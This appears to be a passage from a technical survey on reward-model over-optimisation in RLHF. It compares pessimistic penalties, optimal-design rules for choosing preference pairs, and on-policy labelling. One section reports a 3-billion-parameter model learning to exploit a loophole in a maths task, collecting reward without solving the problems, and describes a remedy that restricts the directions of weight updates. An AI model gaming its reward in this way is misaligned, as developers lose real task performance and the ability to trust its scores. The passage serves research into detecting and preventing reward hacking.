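SignCert-PO usually beat AdvPO, which shows that AdvPO's summary of the preference data, a matrix of raw embeddings, isn't needed. The data may still contain useful information about where a reward model is wrong, because that matrix is a poor substitute for F.

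A simpler variant replaces the distance ‖φ − φ̄‖ with a constant, so that only the size of the advantage matters, not feature directions. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR it reached 54.3 per cent, compared with 47.0 for AdvPO and 60.0 for SignCert-PO. About 85 per cent of SignCert-PO's improvement over ordinary training therefore requires no information about directions. That share comes from learning less from responses whose advantage is close to zero, because any noise in the reward model is likely to reverse its sign. The remaining 5.7 points are about three standard errors, based on three runs of each method.

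The size of the advantage also confounds a test of whether the radius identifies errors. Before any reinforcement learning, advantages with a larger radius agreed in sign with the gold model more often. The policy was fixed, so neither KL nor training time could have produced the result. But large advantages have large radii, and a large advantage is more likely to have the right sign regardless of the features. A study of F would have to compare responses with equal advantages and different uncertainties.

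When the compared responses are independent draws from the reference policy and reward differences are small, F is proportional to S, which we can estimate by sampling, without human labels. A method that ignores the preference data could then match one that uses F.

| Method | What it uses to measure uncertainty | Source of the compared responses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO, original experiments | Raw embeddings of compared responses | Public datasets |
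| InfoRM's distance penalty | Covariance of reference responses | Public datasets |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | Curvature of the preference likelihood | Reference policy |
| SignCert-PO | Distance from the group's average, with no matrix | Reference policy |

The one method based on curvature used comparisons from the reference policy, where F should add least to what can be learned from sampling. The two tests on public datasets, where F and S could differ a great deal, used other matrices. A more informative experiment would run SignCert-PO on a dataset with a deliberate gap, such as pairs matched for length, and compare a ball, an ellipsoid set by S and an ellipsoid set by F. If the F version did no better than the other two, the case for using Fisher information in a penalty would be weak.

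Researchers also disagree about whether to penalise each response separately or use a shared worst case. Zhang and colleagues consider separate penalties too pessimistic, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking* argues that a shared worst case can't distinguish reliable rewards from unreliable ones. AdvPO's deduction does vary with a response's features, but it doesn't depend on the size of the response's advantage. For the average reward of a linear model, the shared worst case is mathematically right, because the weights can't be wrong in opposite directions at once. In experiments, AdvPO beat a version of itself with separate penalties, but SignCert-PO, which uses separate penalties, usually beat AdvPO. SignCert-PO also changed the matrix and the way the penalty enters training, so these results don't settle which approach is better.

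### When pessimism costs more than it saves

Stronger penalties can make a proxy look more reliable while making the policy worse, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows for Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR. The top row gives the fraction of advantages that SignCert-PO reversed. Accuracy is how often the proxy and gold models agreed, averaged over training.

| Fraction reversed | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
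|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy accuracy (per cent) | 65.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Win rate (per cent) | 66.9 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 53.6 |

At every step, accuracy rose and the win rate fell. A policy that avoids all responses with uncertain rewards stays where the proxy is accurate, but it also gives up good responses. So neither low uncertainty nor a proxy that remains accurate is enough to show that a penalty has helped.

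The benefit also depended on the reward model. For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO helped most when the proxy was trained on only 116,000 comparisons. With 2.3 million, which was enough for the proxy to overfit, the unpenalised policy won 64.1 per cent of the time and the penalised versions won between 43.0 and 56.1 per cent. These are single runs, and the scores moved unevenly as the penalty changed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But all six penalty strengths lowered the win rate, even though each raised the proxy's accuracy.

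This pattern fits the idea that pessimism helps most when data are scarce. It fits equally well the simpler explanation that any restraint helps a policy that would otherwise collapse and holds back one that would not. The unpenalised Pythia policy trained on 116,000 comparisons collapsed badly, but the Qwen policy did not.

### Directions in the policy's weights

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "direction" in a different sense, to mean a direction in the policy's weights. The method subtracts a weight matrix's initial values from its current ones and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the change into components ordered by size. The largest component gives the dominant direction of the update.

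A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it collect reward without solving them. Between steps 20 and 80, the dominant direction stayed fairly constant in a clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In the run with reward hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1. Under ordinary training, the model had learned to exploit the loophole by about step 50, so the change of direction may reflect the switch from solving problems to using the loophole rather than cause it.

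Their remedy is to train briefly on clean examples, find the dominant directions of that update, and restrict later training to them. This is a more direct test of causation. After two passes through the data, the true reward was 0 under ordinary training and between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. Peak true reward differed much less, at 0.505 for ordinary training and up to 0.541 with the restriction. As with SignCert-PO, the main benefit was preventing a collapse. The method also depends on clean examples, which provide information about the intended behaviour that a reward model's uncertainty can't.

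These results don't show whether policies exploit poorly determined parts of a reward model, because the task had no learned reward model and no human comparisons from which to compute F. Even when F can be computed, a single direction in the policy's weights can change length, tone and accuracy together, and the comparisons may determine the reward for some of these well and for others poorly. Deng and colleagues' method could be combined with Fisher information by measuring how each policy direction changes the average features of the responses. If that change is u, the resulting uncertainty in the reward is √(uᵀF⁻¹u). A researcher could then check whether the directions that appear during reward hacking have unusually large uncertainty relative to the divergence they cause.

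## Whether new comparisons in weakly constrained directions repair the reward model

A pessimistic penalty keeps a policy away from uncertain rewards but does not change the reward model. New comparisons can remove the uncertainty, so they test more directly whether low information causes over-optimisation. Suppose developers have trained a reward model, optimised a policy against it and can collect a fixed number of extra labels. They label either random pairs or the pairs that add the most information about the features the policy has changed, then retrain the reward model and optimise again. If low information was the cause, over-optimisation should begin later with the targeted labels than with the random ones.

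In the example with accuracy and length, 100 more pairs of the original kind would raise the information about the length weight from 2 to 2.2 and lower the standard deviation of the policy's predicted gain from 3.5 to 3.4. If the 100 new pairs instead differed only in length, by one unit, the information would rise to 26 and the standard deviation would fall to 1.0. Neither set would help if the raters overvalue length.

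Misspecification makes the result harder to interpret. In the earlier example of a reward model that is linear in length, labelling some longer answers removed most of the error, although F had implied very little uncertainty. New labels on a policy's latest responses can therefore repair a reward model even when F implies little uncertainty. To tell whether an improvement comes from constraining weak directions or from reducing the error due to misspecification, a researcher needs to compare the effect of labelling random pairs of the current policy's responses with that of labelling pairs chosen from the same policy's responses using F.

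### Choosing the next comparison

Statisticians have studied how to choose informative observations since long before language models, under the name of optimal design. Three of their criteria are:

- D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of F and so minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights.
- A-optimality, which minimises the trace of F⁻¹, the sum of the variances of the individual weights.
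- G-optimality, which minimises the largest variance uᵀF⁻¹u over a list of predictions that matter.

A new pair with difference features d adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to F. In the running example, F has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, and the fitted weights are 1 and 0.4. Suppose the developers can label one of three pairs next, and the G-optimality list contains only the predicted gain from the policy's shift of 2 in accuracy and 5 in length.

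| Next pair differs by | Predicted chance of the likelier choice | Determinant of F | Trace of F⁻¹ | Variance of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No new pair) | | 400 | 0.505 | 12.5 |
| 1 in accuracy | 73 per cent | 400 | 0.505 | 12.5 |
| 2 in length | 69 per cent | 571 | 0.355 | 8.8 |
| 2 in accuracy and 5 in length | 98 per cent | 488 | 0.415 | 10.3 |

All three criteria select the length pair. If the developers measured length in words instead of units of 200 words, A-optimality would select the accuracy pair, because the variance of the length weight would be 40,000 times smaller and the accuracy pair would reduce the trace most. The other two criteria would still select the length pair, because changing units multiplies every determinant by the same factor and does not change the variance of a predicted gain.

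D- and G-optimality also agree more generally, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that shows this for the unweighted matrix. If developers divide their labels among the candidates to maximise the matrix's determinant, the largest prediction variance over those candidates equals the number of features divided by the number of labels. For 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, this variance is 0.04, or at least 0.16 after including the p(1 − p) weights, and no design can determine thousands of weights from only a few hundred labels.

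The criteria undervalue the last pair in the table, which compares a typical response from the optimised policy with one from the reference policy. The fitted model gives a 98 per cent probability that people will prefer the optimised response, so p(1 − p) is only 0.018. But the true reward of that response is 0.5 lower, and people would choose it 38 per cent of the time. If p were the true probability, adding this pair would raise the determinant to almost 1,600. When a policy has exploited a reward model, F computed from that model undervalues the comparison most likely to expose the problem. Leaving out the p(1 − p) weights would rank this pair first.

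### Selecting pairs by Fisher information

Shen and colleagues tested D-optimality on reward models for language-model responses. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B to generate responses to prompts from Anthropic's harmless and helpful datasets, and took the labels from gold reward models. Their reward model was a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, which took frozen embeddings of the prompt and response as input. They computed F from the last hidden layer, so it was only a 64-by-64 matrix.

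In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them before retraining the whole network. There were too many possible batches to search for the one with the largest determinant, so they ranked each pair by how much the determinant for the full pool would change with a small change in that pair's weight. This is equivalent to ranking by p(1 − p)dᵀM⁻¹d, where M is the Fisher matrix of all the candidates. The method is fast, but two nearly identical pairs can both rank near the top.

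Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including:

- D-optimality for the new batch alone.
- A "past-aware" version, which adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant.
- The determinant of the unweighted matrix.
- Entropy sampling, which selects pairs with a predicted probability closest to a half.
- Maximum difference, which selects pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward.
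- A coreset method, which looks for a small set of pairs that gives nearly the same fit as the whole pool.
- BatchBALD, which uses a Bayesian network to select the pairs whose outcomes should reveal most about its parameters.

The two versions of D-optimality reached a given performance with fewer labels than entropy sampling, maximum difference and the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. Both did better still with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. The past-aware version should help most when earlier labels are unbalanced, as in the running example, where a batch chosen without regard to those labels could use many of its own on accuracy again. In these experiments, each round drew new prompts at random, which probably left less imbalance to correct.

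Shen and colleagues measured the reward model's rank correlation with the gold model over 500 responses to each test prompt, and the gold reward of the response the reward model scored highest. The first measures accuracy, and the second gives the result of best-of-n selection at a nominal divergence of 5.2 nats. They trained no policy, and a single value of n can't show whether gold reward peaks later. The results are good evidence that F identifies useful labels, but only indirect evidence that those labels delay over-optimisation.

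Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair responses to different prompts, which improved efficiency in most cases, especially for entropy sampling. Part of the gain may depend on using a gold model as the rater. If the gold model was trained only on pairs that share a prompt, its reward has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, but it will still confidently rank a recipe against a piece of code. People may have no consistent opinion about which is better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single reward comparable across prompts, and that a reward learned on some prompts may not carry over to others.

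Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimality waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. They score each pair by taking the half-width of the confidence interval on its reward difference and subtracting the absolute predicted difference. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either response might be better. If the interval extends two standard deviations each way, the three pairs in the table score −0.9, 2.0 and 3.1. The highest score belongs to the policy's response against the reference response, because the predicted gain of 4 has a standard deviation of 3.5 and could still be a loss.

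Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than G-optimality. Suppose each candidate pair tests one of d features, and every weight is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, G-optimality needs d/ε² labels to get the sign of every weight right, while their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 for G-optimality and 200 for their rule.

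On Anthropic's human preference data, with frozen Gemma 2B features, D-optimality did well early and then improved slowly. Selecting the pairs predicted to be closest started slowly and caught up, and Zhao and Jun's rule did best overall. Reward models trained on the comparisons their rule selected also chose better responses from sets of eight, according to two judge models, though the advantage over D-optimality was small and some confidence intervals included zero. Knowing which of two responses is better may not be enough for policy training, which also depends on the size of the difference. Zhao and Jun leave open the effect on trained policies.

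### Learning what the policy will use

Under D-optimality, a 10 per cent increase in information counts equally for every feature, including features that no policy is likely to change. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead derive a criterion for DPO from the quality of the final policy.

Let π* be the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. Any other policy π falls short of that maximum by exactly τ · KL(π ‖ π*). If the two policies' parameters differ by a small amount δ, the shortfall is approximately

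(τ/2) δᵀIδ,

where I is the Fisher information of the policy. It is the covariance of the gradient of log π over the responses the policy writes. The matrix F describes how much the labels reveal about a parameter, whereas I describes how much changing the parameter would alter the policy's behaviour. An estimation error in a direction where I is small costs little because the policy writes almost the same responses.

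With n comparisons, the covariance of δ is roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the selected pairs and g is the gradient of the reward difference implied by the policy. Averaging δᵀIδ over datasets then gives a shortfall proportional to

tr(IΣ⁻¹)/n.

Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a lower bound of the same form for any method trained on the same comparisons. Both bounds require that n is large enough, that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains π*. When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from normalisation, I is the covariance of those features across the policy's responses. The criterion is then the earlier ratio of movement to information, summed over directions, except that it omits the p(1 − p) weights and uses the covariance under the optimal policy.

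Suppose the policy's responses have a variance of 4 in length and 0.04 in emoji use, and each candidate pair differs by 1 in one of the two. With 1,100 labels, D-optimality gives 550 to each feature. The trace is smallest with 1,000 labels on length and 100 on emojis, which makes it 40 per cent lower than the even split does. This kind of criterion, which averages prediction variance over the cases that matter, is called I-optimality. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), a paper on promoting online content, points out that I-optimality reduces to A-optimality only if those cases vary equally in every direction.

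To apply the criterion, developers generate many responses to each prompt, find the distribution over candidate pairs that minimises the trace, and sample pairs from it for labelling. The optimal policy is unknown, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy's parameters instead and prove that this loses little if the two policies are close. Under strong optimisation, however, they are not close. A feature that hardly varies in the reference policy's responses would get few labels, even if the policy later came to rely on it.

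In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the substitute worked nearly as well as the design based on the true optimum. It reduced the shortfall by 4 to 44 per cent compared with Dope, an earlier optimal-design method, and by 58 to 61 per cent compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Han and colleagues then tried it on two language-model tasks. For film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons and scored sentiment with a separate classifier. Training on selected pairs gave more reward at a given KL divergence than training on the first 175 pairs or on arbitrary ones. For Anthropic's dialogue data, they trained Pythia 2.8B on half or 60 per cent of 160,800 existing pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policies trained on selected pairs beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than those trained on arbitrary pairs.

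These experiments measure policy quality, but they don't establish that weighting by I caused the results. The language-model tests include no D-optimal baseline, and any rule that selects pairs with larger differences might have beaten arbitrary pairs. The tests also don't show whether better-chosen pairs postponed a decline in true reward as optimisation continued.

### Labels on the policy's own responses

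Developers often label whatever the policy now writes instead of choosing which features to test. Lambert describes the need for this "on-policy" data as one of the two main challenges in collecting preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how on-policy data affected over-optimisation over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of its answers, and a new proxy reward model was trained on the labelled pairs. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million.

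After the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the proxy on the labels from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but that proxy had four times as many labels as the first-round proxy. A version trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts had the same number of labels as the first-round proxy and still improved substantially, so the choice of responses to label made a difference by itself. That version had four random seeds, compared with eight for the others.

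Every design still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds, and the gains became small after the third. Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues didn't compute Fisher information or select pairs by uncertainty. A proxy one hundredth the size of the gold model probably can't reproduce all its judgements, so the new labels may have helped by changing which inaccurate reward model fitted the data best.

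Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, come closer to the comparison that would separate these explanations. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and its reward model together, using a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the rater. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. One version of the algorithm sent the rater two of them at random. Another used 100 small networks to predict the rater's choice for every pair, and sent the pair for which the predicted probabilities varied most across the networks. When the networks differ only slightly, this variance is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the reward difference. Ranking pairs this way is similar to ranking them by D-optimality, but favours close calls more strongly.

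Labelling random pairs of the current policy's responses gave much better results than labelling the original policy's responses in advance, and selecting pairs by ensemble variance improved the results further. With selection, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of 200,000 labels collected in advance. The random and selected pairs both came from the current policy, so the extra gain from selection is good evidence that uncertainty can show where labels are useful. But the experiment used ensemble variance rather than F, and it measured the win rate for a given number of labels, not gold reward as optimisation intensified.

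Asghari and colleagues also found that online training collapsed after some number of batches even when it labelled the policy's own responses throughout, which fits poorly with the low-information view. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, a change that gives the reward model no new information about preferences. At least some collapses therefore seem to come from the way the policy learns.

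In related work, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) found that retraining with highly rewarded responses on which their reward models disagreed let policy training run three times as long before reward hacking appeared. However, they assumed the labels for these responses instead of collecting them.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result against uncertainty-based selection. They collected responses from 30 language models, selected one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge each pair. They used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The figures are gains over the starting model, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four benchmarks for the policy.

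| Selection rule | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By that standard, training on the most uncertain pairs produced an equally good reward model but a clearly worse policy. Their explanation is that a large gap in quality gives a clearer signal than two similar answers. DPO also learns from the preferred responses themselves, so their quality matters, and this policy was never optimised against the reward model in the other column. The result is a reason for caution about training policies directly on uncertain pairs, but it is weaker evidence about whether those pairs would make a reward model harder to exploit.

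### When better-aimed labels mislead

A pair of answers that is ideal for estimating a weight can be a poor one for getting useful judgments from raters. To test length separately from accuracy, for example, developers need two answers with the same content and different lengths. They can pad one answer, but raters may dislike the padding in a way that doesn't apply to the longer explanations a policy would write. A direction in a network's feature space may not correspond to anything raters can see.

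Raters may split evenly on a comparison because they overlooked a subtle error, as Xing's model of attention shows. F then greatly overstates how much information their labels provide, and a rule that selects close calls would keep collecting such labels.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that use Fisher information to choose annotators as well as pairs. These methods could send difficult comparisons to people who notice more. However, an annotator who consistently follows an irrelevant taste can look as informative as one who consistently judges quality.

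Using earlier labels to choose new pairs also weakens the guarantees based on F⁻¹. The confidence interval that Zhao and Jun use requires that the choice of pairs not depend on previous labels. One of their algorithms therefore has raters label all the selected pairs again, and fits the final reward model only to the new labels.

Biased raters are the most serious limit, because targeted labels can then reduce the reward model's uncertainty without correcting its error. Suppose the raters who labelled the earlier 100 pairs, which differed by one unit in length, value length at 0.4, while the developers' true value is −0.5. The fitted weight stays near 0.4, and the policy's shift still lowers the true reward by 0.5. But the standard deviation of the predicted gain falls from 3.5 to 1.0, and the worst-case gain over the 95 per cent ellipsoid rises from −4.7 to 1.6. A pessimistic method that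 would have kept the reference policy before the new labels would therefore prefer the shift after them.
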